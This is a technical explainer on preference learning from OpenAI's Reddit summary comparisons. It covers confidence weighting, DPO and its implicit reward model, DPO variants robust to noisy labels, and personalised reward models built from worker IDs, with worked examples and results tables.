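The weighted method did better on average than training on human labels, but this doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights. The earlier method also trained its small model differently and produced worse labels. On chatbot answers, the earlier method's small models matched people's choices 54.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.8% for those trained by Afzali and colleagues. The human labels had no weights, so comparing against the first column doesn't isolate the effect of weighting either.

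Another problem is that Afzali and colleagues judged the policies with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, which may be unreliable when two policies are close in quality. They also ran each experiment only once.

The comparison of weighting with filtering is more informative, though it used chatbot answers rather than Reddit summaries. Weighting every pair by confidence averaged 72.3% over six tests, while keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs averaged 68.5%.

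*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also uses $2p-1$, but multiplies the difference between the two summaries' scores by it inside the DPO loss, so a pair with $p = 0.5$ again has no effect. The paper reports better results than with yes-or-no labels on several tasks, including Reddit summaries, especially when most of the labels had only moderate confidence. Its probabilities came from another language model, PaLM 2.

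Neither paper tests the labelers' own marks on the 9-point scale as weights. OpenAI's filtering result is a reason to try this, since the low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still worth keeping.

### Can a model tell which pairs divide people?

Weights from a model can only be as accurate as its estimate of how people would split. In principle, a Bradley-Terry reward model already provides this estimate, because it should give nearly equal scores to two answers that divide people evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged most pairs. They counted a pair as divisive if people disagreed about which answer was better and at least one person had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

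Each model was then tested on how well it ranked strongly divisive pairs above the others, where guessing would score 50%. Reward models that give each answer a single score got between 40% and 49%, even when trained on every individual label.

Zhang and colleagues did better with models that predict a spread of opinion. One model gives each answer an average score and a variance, then looks for pairs with close averages and large variances. It scored 61.5% on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy at predicting preferences was almost the same as an ordinary reward model's. Another model predicts how many people would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5, and it scored 64.8% on HelpSteer2. Both models are still far from reliable.

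A small difference in scores can mean that two answers are about equally good or that people have strong and opposite views about them. In the chatbot data, opposite views often came from taste. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref, and in 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Length may have divided OpenAI's labelers less, because the instructions asked for concise summaries and OpenAI had filtered the posters' own summaries to a narrower range of lengths.

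The reason for a 50–50 split doesn't affect the accuracy ceiling, but it does matter when deciding what to do with the pair. If labelers saw little difference between the summaries, giving the pair less weight loses little information. If half strongly preferred one summary and half the other, the pair contains information about individual labelers that a single shared score can't represent. OpenAI's confidence marks could help separate these cases on pairs that several people judged, because labelers who see little difference should mark near the middle of the scale and those with strong opposing views near its two ends.

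## How was the dataset reused for direct preference optimization?

OpenAI trained a reward model on its comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy against the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and used OpenAI's data in one of their three tests.

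Labeler disagreement also limits DPO. A policy trained with DPO implicitly defines a reward model, and that model's accuracy has the same upper limit as any other reward model's.

### From a reward to a policy

To stop a policy from over-optimizing its reward model, developers usually penalize it for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the imitation-trained policy. For each post $x$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

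$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

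Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and summary A scores 1.1 points higher than summary B. The best policy multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{1.1/0.5}$, or about 9. With a larger $\beta$ the odds would change less.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible summary. Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

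The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post. The $Z(x)$ term is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the ordinary reward-model loss, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

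As before, $y_c$ is the chosen summary and $y_r$ the rejected one. Training needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to these summaries. Because the policy doesn't have to generate summaries during training, DPO takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

### The reward model inside the policy

The policy's implicit reward for a summary is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is positive if training has made the policy more likely to write that summary. Researchers can test it like any reward model, by counting how often the summary the labeler chose gets the higher implicit reward.

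Direct preference optimization gives each summary one implicit reward, regardless of which labeler is judging. Its accuracy therefore has the same ceiling as a separate reward model's, which is between 72% and 83% on OpenAI's training comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that makes the same predictions, so DPO loses no generality in principle. But the proof allows any policy, and a real model with limited parameters can't represent every policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three answers and one adjustable parameter in which DPO can reverse a preference, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. OpenAI chose its summary pairs without a systematic plan, so their frequencies are partly accidental.

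Huang and colleagues trained DPO policies and separate reward models on OpenAI's comparisons, using the same data in the same order. The policies' implicit rewards were less accurate than the reward models on the validation data at all three model sizes.

One reason they suggest is that a separate reward model can change a score a lot by adjusting its final layer, while a DPO policy has to change the probabilities of many words. With their $\beta$ of 0.05, a score gap of 1.1 requires the log-probability gap between two summaries to shift by 22, compared with 2.2 for a $\beta$ of 0.5. They also used the learning rate and single pass through the data they had chosen for the reward models, which may not have suited DPO.

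Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned the two methods separately, mostly on chatbot data. When the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, the methods were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets it was more accurate in over 90%, though the average difference was only about 3 points.

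This may also explain Huang and colleagues' result, because OpenAI's validation split contains many kinds of summaries that the training split doesn't. Lin and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the Reddit comparisons and tested it on OpenAI's news articles, where the implicit reward again did worse.

More recent measurements use other data. In *RMGAP* (2026), the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained with DPO picked the right answer in 55.4% of pairs, while a separate reward model of the same size, also built on Llama 3.1, did so in 68.0%. The two models had different training data, so DPO may not account for the whole gap.

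A policy trained with DPO can have an accurate implicit reward and still be more likely to write the worse summary. Suppose the reference model is 100 times more likely to write summary B than summary A, and 75% of people prefer A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy raises A's odds relative to B by a factor of 9, so it is still about 11 times more likely to write B. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely reverses which of two answers a model is more likely to write.

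### The 2023 experiment on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues started from a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that other developers had trained to imitate Reddit summaries. They trained it on OpenAI's comparisons with DPO, using a $\beta$ of 0.5 that they had hardly tuned. For comparison, they trained a reward model on the same data and used PPO to train the same starting model against it.

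None of the compared summaries came from GPT-J. Rafailov and colleagues describe them as samples from a similar model trained to imitate human-written summaries, but OpenAI's data also includes many summaries by the Reddit posters themselves and some from reinforcement-learning policies. DPO therefore trained GPT-J on comparisons between summaries it might rarely generate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" compared summaries sampled at temperatures from 0 to 1 with the posters' own, using GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, which was PPO's best result at any temperature. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. Training GPT-J to imitate only the chosen summaries barely improved on the starting model, so the rejected summaries evidently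 helped.

DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither policy had trained on. At temperature 0, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding, because a policy can write decent news summaries even if its implicit reward is worse at ranking summaries it didn't write.

Rafailov and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, to check GPT-4's judgments. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of Reddit summaries. One summary in each pair came from PPO at temperature 0, and the table shows how often the other summary won.

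| Other summary | Human judgments | Wins, people | Wins, GPT-4 (simple prompt) | Wins, GPT-4 (concise prompt) | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% | 65% |
| Imitation-trained, temperature 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% | not measured |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% | 87% |

The simple prompt asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points. The concise prompt also asked it to consider precision and brevity, and this reversed the result between DPO and PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because GPT-4's choices with it were closer to the volunteers' choices.

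The volunteers preferred DPO by 58% to 42%. The standard error is about 3.4 points after accounting for two people having judged most pairs, so DPO's lead is probably real. The volunteers were not OpenAI's labelers, so the result is also evidence that a policy trained on one group's choices can produce summaries that another group prefers.

PPO may have been a weak baseline, though. The volunteers preferred it to the imitation-trained model by only 57% to 43%, a lead that could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues later trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy with PPO that beat the posters' summaries nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 judged that test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 57%, but the difference is large. The 2023 experiment shows that DPO can match or beat one PPO run on this data, but not that DPO is the better method.

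### Why a win rate has a different limit

A policy's win rate can be higher than the accuracy ceiling that labeler disagreement sets for a reward model. The reward model has to predict choices between existing summaries, and some pairs are close in quality. The policy writes one of the two summaries being compared, so if it always writes one that everyone prefers, it wins every time, however much labelers disagreed about the training pairs.

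OpenAI's 2019 policy, for example, beat the posters' summaries on 96% of posts even though its labelers often disagreed with one another.

Disagreement among judges limits the win rate a model can reach on a given set of pairs. The volunteers who compared DPO with PPO agreed with each other 65% of the time. By the ceiling formula, DPO would have won only 65% to 77% of their judgments even if it had written the more popular summary in every pair. It actually won 58%. If all the pairs were equally hard, that means DPO wrote the more popular summary in about 65% of them.

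These figures are rough because the agreement rate has a standard error of about 4 points. The limit also depends on the policy, since a much better policy would create more one-sided pairs, and the judges would agree on them more often. They agreed 87% of the time when one of the summaries came from PPO at temperature 1, because that summary was usually worse.

### What a single label does to the loss

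In DPO, as with a separate reward model, the best score gap for a pair depends on how labelers split between the two summaries. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derive the same formula for DPO in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. For a 75–25 split, it gives a gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

The balance arises because DPO gives a label more weight when the policy's implicit reward contradicts it. When the implicit reward for the popular summary is 1.1 higher than for the other, each label for the popular summary has a weight of 0.25 and each label against it has a weight of 0.75. With 75 labels for it and 25 against, the total weights are equal and the gap in implicit reward stops growing.

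Most of OpenAI's pairs have only one label, so no opposing label on the same pair limits the gap between the chosen and rejected summaries. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the lowest possible loss would require a policy that never writes the rejected summary. A large $\beta$ slows the policy's approach to that point but doesn't prevent it. The gap stays reasonable only if the policy learns from similar pairs, some of which have opposite labels, or if training stops before the policy memorizes individual choices.

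In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's weighting can amplify wrong labels. If the policy favors a summary by 2 points, a label against it gets about seven times the weight of a label for it. This is harmful when the label is a mistake, but if it reflects a real minority view, the weighting keeps the gap between the summaries at the right size.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries. *From r to Q* (2024) reports that on the Reddit data both rewards fell during DPO training while the gap between them widened. The policy was becoming less likely to write even the chosen summaries and more likely to write summaries that no labeler had compared.

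### Variants for noisy labels

The simplest remedy is label smoothing, called conservative DPO (cDPO), which treats each label as having probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The loss becomes $1-\varepsilon$ times the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss with the label reversed. For a single label, this loss is smallest at a finite gap, $\log\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$.

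*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a different correction, rDPO, which subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\text{loss}(y_c, y_r) - \varepsilon\,\text{loss}(y_r, y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this undoes the effect of random flips. It fails at $\varepsilon = 50\%$, where the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5 to 20% covers most real annotation noise. The table gives the gap with the lowest loss when $\varepsilon$ is 20%.

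| Loss | 75 of 100 labels favor the summary | One label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.10 | no limit |
| cDPO | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 2.40 | no limit |

Label smoothing narrows the gap, which keeps the model from relying too much on one label but makes the gap too small where the model has already averaged over many labels. rDPO instead widens the gap, on the assumption that many of the minority labels were wrong, and doesn't protect a model that memorizes single labels.

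Another variant, IPO, replaces the logistic loss with the squared distance from a fixed target gap. For a pair with a single label, the loss is then lowest at a finite gap. If the labels split 75–25, it is lowest at half the target.

Qu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to test these methods on OpenAI's comparisons, after flipping some labels at random. GPT-5.1 compared each method's summaries of 800 posts with those of plain DPO. The loss rates below are calculated from the win rates and combined score that Qu and colleagues published. The remaining comparisons were ties.

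| Method | Wins / losses, 20% flipped | Wins / losses, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14% / 36% | 11% / 26% |
| IPO | 10% / 52% | 11% / 24% |
| rDPO | 45% / 13% | 52% / 11% |
| Dr.DPO | 55% / 11% | 50% / 13% |
| PACMR-DPO | 62% / 14% | 61% / 12% |

Dr.DPO is based on distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for data somewhat different from its training set. PACMR-DPO, the paper's own method, learns a weight for each pair so that the policy's preferences stay the same when a post is translated into Chinese and back. With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for unflipped pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were much closer, at 0.56 and 0.41.

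Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO even though the data had many wrong labels. The calculation above suggests that this is because smoothing shrinks the gaps, which keeps the policy closer to the imitation-trained model, while rDPO lets it move further away. A smaller $\beta$ would also let plain DPO move further, so part of the ranking may reflect how far each method moved the policy rather than how well it handled wrong labels. Random flips are also an imperfect model of these labelers, who disagreed most on close pairs.

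The ranking doesn't hold on other data either. *PLC-DPO* (2026) compares similar methods on four chatbot datasets. Dr.DPO hardly helped, averaging a 50.3% win rate against plain DPO, while rDPO averaged 55.5%.

Liang and colleagues combine a loss that reduces the influence of strongly contradicted labels with a filter that removes the pairs with the highest loss. They report that flipping 40% of labels lowered win rates by at most 4% on three datasets, including the Reddit summaries. They also show why plain DPO's loss is a poor filter. If 60% of people prefer the better summary in each pair and 30% of labels are flipped, the policy's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the loss reliably separates right labels from wrong ones.

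A model that predicts people's choices better doesn't necessarily write better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* illustrates this with an artificial problem that has 100 possible actions. cDPO fitted the preference data accurately, but its policy most often chose an action with a low reward, because such actions were common in the training data. Plain DPO put more probability on high-reward actions.

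### What the reuse left out

Rafailov and colleagues define their training data as triples of a post, a chosen summary and a rejected summary. The loss does not use the worker ID, the confidence mark or the labeler's notes, so a choice marked 9 counts the same as one marked 6, and two labelers with opposite tastes look like one inconsistent person.

Repeated labels can be kept only as repeated triples. The wedding-dress example, with its 4–3 vote, would become seven triples, four favoring one summary and three favoring the other. Together they imply a gap of $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29, which is sensible for such a close vote. Keeping only the majority label would leave one triple and no limit on the gap.

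Some of this information would be easy to restore. cDPO can use a different $\varepsilon$ for each pair, so $\varepsilon$ could be smaller when the labeler was more confident. Where several people judged a pair, $\varepsilon$ could be the minority's share of the votes. Using the worker ID would require a larger change, because the policy or its reward would have to depend on who is judging.

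## How do worker IDs let a reward model learn one labeler's preferences?

A personalised reward model can give the same summary different scores for different labelers, because its score $r(x, y, u)$ depends on the labeler $u$ as well as the post $x$ and the summary $y$. The Bradley-Terry model applies as before, except that both scores in a comparison are for the same labeler. The worker ID on each record identifies that labeler, so training can fit the labeler's scores to the choice they made.

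A reward model that uses worker IDs can exceed the accuracy limit for shared models only if labelers differ from one another in consistent ways. Suppose 70% of choices on a pair favor summary A. If 70% of labelers always choose A and the rest always choose B, a model that has learned each labeler's preferences can predict every choice. If every labeler instead chooses A 70% of the time, knowing who is judging doesn't help. Two randomly chosen labelers agree 58% of the time in both cases, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show how much a personalised model could gain.

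The simplest approach would be to train a separate reward model for each labeler, but this requires many comparisons from each one and ignores what labelers have in common. Because most pairs have only one label, a model has to use a labeler's choices on many different pairs to learn, for example, that they prefer short summaries. Researchers have therefore usually shared most of the model across labelers and learned a small part for each one.

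### Weights on shared reward functions

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, score each summary with several reward functions that all labelers share. A labeler's own score is a weighted average of the results:

$$r(x, y, u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y), \qquad w_{u,k} \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k} = 1$$

Here $\phi_k$ is one of the $K$ shared functions and $w_{u,k}$ is the labeler's weight on it. Suppose there are two functions, one measuring coverage and the other brevity. The first labeler puts 80% of the weight on coverage, and the second puts 70% on brevity.

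| Summary | Coverage | Brevity | Score for first labeler | Score for second labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.70 |

The first labeler prefers A 62% of the time, and the second prefers B 68% of the time. The preferred summary changes at a coverage weight of 60%. A shared model has to pick the same summary for both labelers, so its best option is B, which matches their choices 53% of the time on average. A personalised model would pick A for the first labeler and B for the second, matching their choices 65% of the time on average.

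If A had scored higher on both functions, no set of weights would have put B ahead. In this model, labelers can rank a pair differently only when each summary scores higher than the other on one of the functions.

Bose and colleagues start from the Skywork reward model, which turns a post and summary into a list of 4,096 numbers. Each shared reward function is a weighted sum of those numbers and has no name like "coverage". Training finds the functions and the weight each labeler gives them together, by minimizing the ordinary reward-model loss, averaged first over each labeler's comparisons and then over labelers. Every labeler so has the same influence, however many comparisons they made. Bose and colleagues choose the number of functions, between 2 and 50, by testing on held-out data. With five functions and 20 labelers, the model learns 20,580 numbers, only 100 of which are specific to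 individual labelers.

LoRe borrows from recommendation systems, which predict what someone will like from a few of their ratings and many other people's ratings. Those systems can learn a separate set of numbers for every item, but there are too many possible summaries to do that here, so LoRe learns functions that can score any text.

For a new labeler, LoRe freezes the functions and fits only the weights, which in the two-function example means estimating one number. If every pair involved the same trade-off as A and B, 50 comparisons would give the weight on coverage with a standard error of about 0.12. That is precise enough to tell the two labelers apart, but not to tell whether a labeler near the 60% mark is above or below it. Each extra function adds another weight to estimate from the same 50 choices.

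Park, Liu and colleagues use a similar formula, $r(x, y, u) = \psi(x, y) \cdot \theta_u$, in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Here $\psi$ is a list of $k$ features that all labelers share, and $\theta_u$ holds one labeler's weights on those features, which can be negative. They tested their approach on the five most active labelers in OpenAI's data, with 5,373 comparisons each. They also propose sorting labelers into groups and training one model per group, which takes less data from each person.

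The theoretical results explain why sharing a representation across labelers helps. One part of the error comes from the representation and shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all labelers grows. Another part comes from the labeler's own weights and shrinks only with that person's comparisons, roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $n$ comparisons. Halving this part therefore takes four times as many comparisons from the same person.

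The proof assumes that labelers' weights differ in every direction the representation allows. OpenAI's labelers may not satisfy this, because the company selected and trained them to judge by a common standard.

### Starting weights that adapt in one step

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, also use weights on shared reward functions, but they learn good starting values for the weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives every labeler the same starting weights $w_0$ and adjusts them with one step of gradient descent:

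$$w_u = w_0 - \eta\,\nabla L_u(w_0)$$

$L_u$ is the reward-model loss on a few of the labeler's comparisons, and $\eta$ sets the step size. During training, the method takes this step using 10% of a seen labeler's training comparisons. It then measures the loss after the step on the other 90% and changes $w_0$ and the reward functions to reduce it. The aim is a starting point from which a few comparisons move the weights in a useful direction.

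In the example with coverage and brevity, suppose both weights start at 0.5, so the model gives A a 44% chance of beating B. If a new labeler chooses A, one step with $\eta = 0.2$ changes the weights to 0.61 for coverage and 0.33 for brevity, and A's chance rises to 53%. Cai and colleagues don't require the weights to add up to 1. A step based on ten comparisons averages the changes from all ten, so a single careless choice has less effect.

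Cai and colleagues also give more weight in training to labelers who are hard to fit. They multiply each labeler's loss $L_u$ on the 90% by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_u - \tau}{\gamma}\right),$$

where the threshold $\tau$ separates the harder half of the labelers from the easier half, and $\gamma$, set to 0.5, controls how sharp the division is. With losses of 0.5 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.6, the multipliers are 0.45 and 0.55, so the harder labeler counts for somewhat more.

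A labeler's high loss can have two causes. The labeler may have unusual but consistent preferences, which the model could learn with more training, or the labeler may be inconsistent. A labeler who chose at random would have an average loss of at least 0.69 under any model, and extra training on those choices would only add noise.

On PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by many people, removing the emphasis on hard labelers lowered accuracy on seen users from 64.8% to 64.5%. Removing the learned starting weights lowered it to 63.1%, so the starting weights seem to matter more.

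*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents VRF, a method that needs no fitting for new labelers. VRF trains an encoder, a network that estimates a labeler's position in a space of preferences from their past comparisons. Each comparison yields its own estimate and a variance. VRF combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with low variance, so the result becomes more certain as comparisons accumulate. Each shared reward function has a position in the same space, and VRF gives more weight to the functions closer to the labeler.

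VRF also makes less confident predictions when the reward functions disagree about a pair. It divides the score difference by $\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the individual functions' score differences, weighted by the labeler's weights. For the second labeler in the example, this raises the predicted chance of choosing A from 32% to 35%.

Lee and colleagues treat this variance as uncertainty about the labeler's reward. But a labeler who consistently values both coverage and brevity would also have a high $s^2$ on this pair, even if the model had learned the weights perfectly. The correction could therefore understate how predictable that labeler is.

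### Distance from an ideal summary

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from an older idea in psychology, the ideal point model. Every labeler has an ideal, and prefers whichever summary is closer to it. PAL places each labeler's ideal point $a_u$ at a weighted mix of $K$ prototype points $p_1, \ldots, p_K$:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,p_k, \qquad r(x, y, u) = -\big\|f(x, y) - f(a_u)\big\|^2$$

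The weights are again non-negative and add up to 1. The function $f$, which PAL learns from everyone's comparisons, maps summaries and ideal points into a space where distance reflects preference.

An ideal point can represent a preference for a certain amount of something. Suppose length is all that matters, and one labeler's ideal is 30 words while another's is 42. Given summaries of 28 and 40 words, the first labeler picks the 28-word summary and the second picks the 40-word one. Given summaries of 40 and 60 words, both pick the 40-word one. A labeler who put a positive weight on length would have picked the 60-word summary. LoRe could represent the same preference only if one of its functions peaked at a certain length.

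The two approaches are closer than they look. Writing $f_1$ and $f_0$ for the positions of two summaries, the difference between their scores is

$$2\,(f_1 - f_0) \cdot f(a_u) - \big(\|f_1\|^2 - \|f_0\|^2\big)$$

The first part adds a personal adjustment, and the second is the same for every labeler. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the post, which makes sense if a request for advice needs a different kind of summary than an embarrassing story does. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

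For a new labeler, PAL keeps $f$ and the prototypes fixed and fits the weights. If that labeler has no comparisons, it can use an average of the labelers in the training data. Because the weights only mix the prototypes, the method can't represent a labeler whose preference falls outside their range. For example, with prototypes at 30 and 42 words, it would place a labeler who wants 60 words at 42.

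PAL also takes little compute to train. On OpenAI's data, Chen and colleagues trained only a network of 594,000 parameters on top of an existing sentence-embedding model with about 105 million parameters.

### An embedding for each labeler

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* personalises the policy itself. Its method, P-DPO, gives each labeler an embedding, a set of learned numbers, with a common part and a personal offset:

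$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

The embedding comes before the post in the model's input, as if it were a few extra words. In the main experiment on Reddit posts, each embedding took up ten token positions. Another version builds the embedding from a weighted mix of a few cluster centers, much as PAL mixes prototypes.

Training uses the DPO loss twice on every comparison:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(e_u) + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}}(e_0)$$

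The first term uses the worker ID, while the second ignores it and trains the common part to suit labelers in general. The paper mostly sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. An unseen labeler gets $e_0$ and therefore an unpersonalised policy.

The same embedding can also personalise a separate reward model if it is placed in front of the text or used as the weights of the final layer. In the second case, the score is the embedding multiplied by the model's internal features, which is the formula Park and colleagues use.

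### The test with seen and unseen labelers

Bose and colleagues designed a test on the labelers' real choices that Cai and colleagues later adopted:

1. Keep the labelers with at least 50 comparisons, which leaves 40 people.
2. Split them at random into 20 seen and 20 unseen labelers.
3. Divide each person's comparisons into a training half and a test half.
4. Train the shared parts of the model on 100 or 150 comparisons from each seen labeler.
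5. Adapt the model to each unseen labeler with 50 comparisons.
6. Measure accuracy on each person's full test half and average over labelers.

Both teams repeated this with 20 random splits. Lee and colleagues also trained on 100 or 150 comparisons per seen labeler, but they repeated each experiment five times and calculated accuracy over all test comparisons pooled.

The choice of average can matter a lot. If a model is right on 70% of 3,000 comparisons by one labeler and 55% of 100 by another, its accuracy is 62.5% averaged over labelers and 69.5% pooled. Averaging over labelers is fairer to the less active ones, but it makes the result depend more on small samples. A labeler who just met the threshold of 50 would have 25 test comparisons, which gives a standard error of almost 10 points. That labeler would also have fewer than the 100 comparisons needed for training, so the least active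 labelers either had well over 50 or contributed fewer than the rest.

The training sets contain only 2,000 or 3,000 comparisons (100 or 150 from each of twenty labelers), about 3 to 5% of what OpenAI used for its final reward model. This limit simulates a service that has little data on each user. But the shared model is trained on the same small set, so the experiments don't show whether a personalised model would beat a shared model trained on the full dataset.

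The test pairs are also more varied than OpenAI's training pairs. Bose and colleagues report about 4,000 comparisons per labeler, and Cai and colleagues about 3,750. Across 40 labelers, that is at least 150,000 comparisons, more than the 92,858 in the public training split, so both teams must have used the validation split too.

An "unseen" labeler also means different things for different methods:

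| Method | Learned for each seen labeler | Used for an unseen labeler |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | weights on reward functions | weights fitted to a few comparisons |
| Meta Reward Modeling | weights on reward functions | starting weights adjusted in one or a few steps |
| VRF | weights on reward functions | weights calculated by the encoder |
| PAL | weights on prototype points | fitted weights, or an average of the seen labelers |
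| P-DPO | an offset from the common embedding | the common embedding |

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on the ten labelers who had made the most comparisons. When they compared it with P-DPO, they used the average for everyone else. Their accuracy on unseen labelers in that test therefore shows how well the model predicts people without any of their previous choices, while LoRe's was measured after 50 choices from each person.

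### Ten labelers with invented preferences

With real labelers, nobody knows how much their preferences differ, so a small gain could mean that the method is weak or that the labelers have similar preferences. To avoid this ambiguity, *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* replaced the choices of the ten labelers with the most training comparisons, keeping their posts, summaries and worker IDs. In the new data, seven labelers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one.

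The training set had 23,299 comparisons, 71% of them from the seven labelers who preferred longer summaries. It included only pairs with both summaries written by imitation-trained policies, because these resembled what the experiment's policy, a version of GPT-J, would write. The same length rules were used to assign some of the unseen labelers in the test data to each side. The table shows how often each policy's implicit reward was higher for the right summary.

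| Method | All ten, pooled | Seven who prefer longer | Three who prefer shorter | Unseen labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| P-DPO, two clusters | 72.8% | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Ordinary DPO favored the longer summary in about three quarters of pairs, whoever was judging, so it was right 75% of the time for the majority and 25% for the minority. P-DPO learned both groups' rules from the worker IDs alone. It helped the majority too, because the minority's choices no longer distorted the majority's scores.

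Ordinary DPO was a weak baseline. Always picking the longer summary would have scored 68.5% on the ten labelers' test comparisons and 63.6% on the unseen labelers', so ordinary DPO fell 8 to 10 points short of what a shared model could easily achieve. P-DPO's lead is about 22 points over the best possible shared model, compared with 32 over ordinary DPO. On unseen labelers, P-DPO scored as far below the length rule as ordinary DPO did.

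Two clusters should be enough for a simulation with exactly two preferences, yet the two-cluster model's accuracy for the minority averaged 51%, with a standard error of 9 points. The paper attributes the better result with five clusters to greater flexibility. But the two-cluster model could in principle represent both preferences, so training more likely failed to find the right division.

Other variations made less difference. Shortening the embedding from ten tokens to one lowered pooled accuracy to 88.8%, and removing the common part lowered it to 88.9%. Training only with the worker ID ($\alpha = 1$) raised it to 93.5% but made accuracy on unseen labelers fluctuate widely during training. In a larger run with 40 labelers, 14 of whom preferred shorter summaries, P-DPO reached 93.0% and ordinary DPO 54.9%.

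The policies also wrote summaries of 50 posts for each of the ten labelers. P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven who preferred longer ones. For the other three, it ended the text immediately and wrote nothing, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The paper counts this as correct because the shortest possible summary is best under the rule. But a real person who prefers the shorter of two decent summaries still wants a summary, so extrapolating this way from real choices would be a serious mistake.

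The experiment shows that P-DPO can find strong, consistent differences between labelers when it has thousands of comparisons from each. Real labelers are a much harder case, partly because they disagree less. OpenAI's labelers agreed on 72% of pairs, while two of the ten simulated labelers, picked at random, would agree on 53%. The simulated labelers also never contradicted themselves, so a perfect personalised model could reach 100% accuracy.

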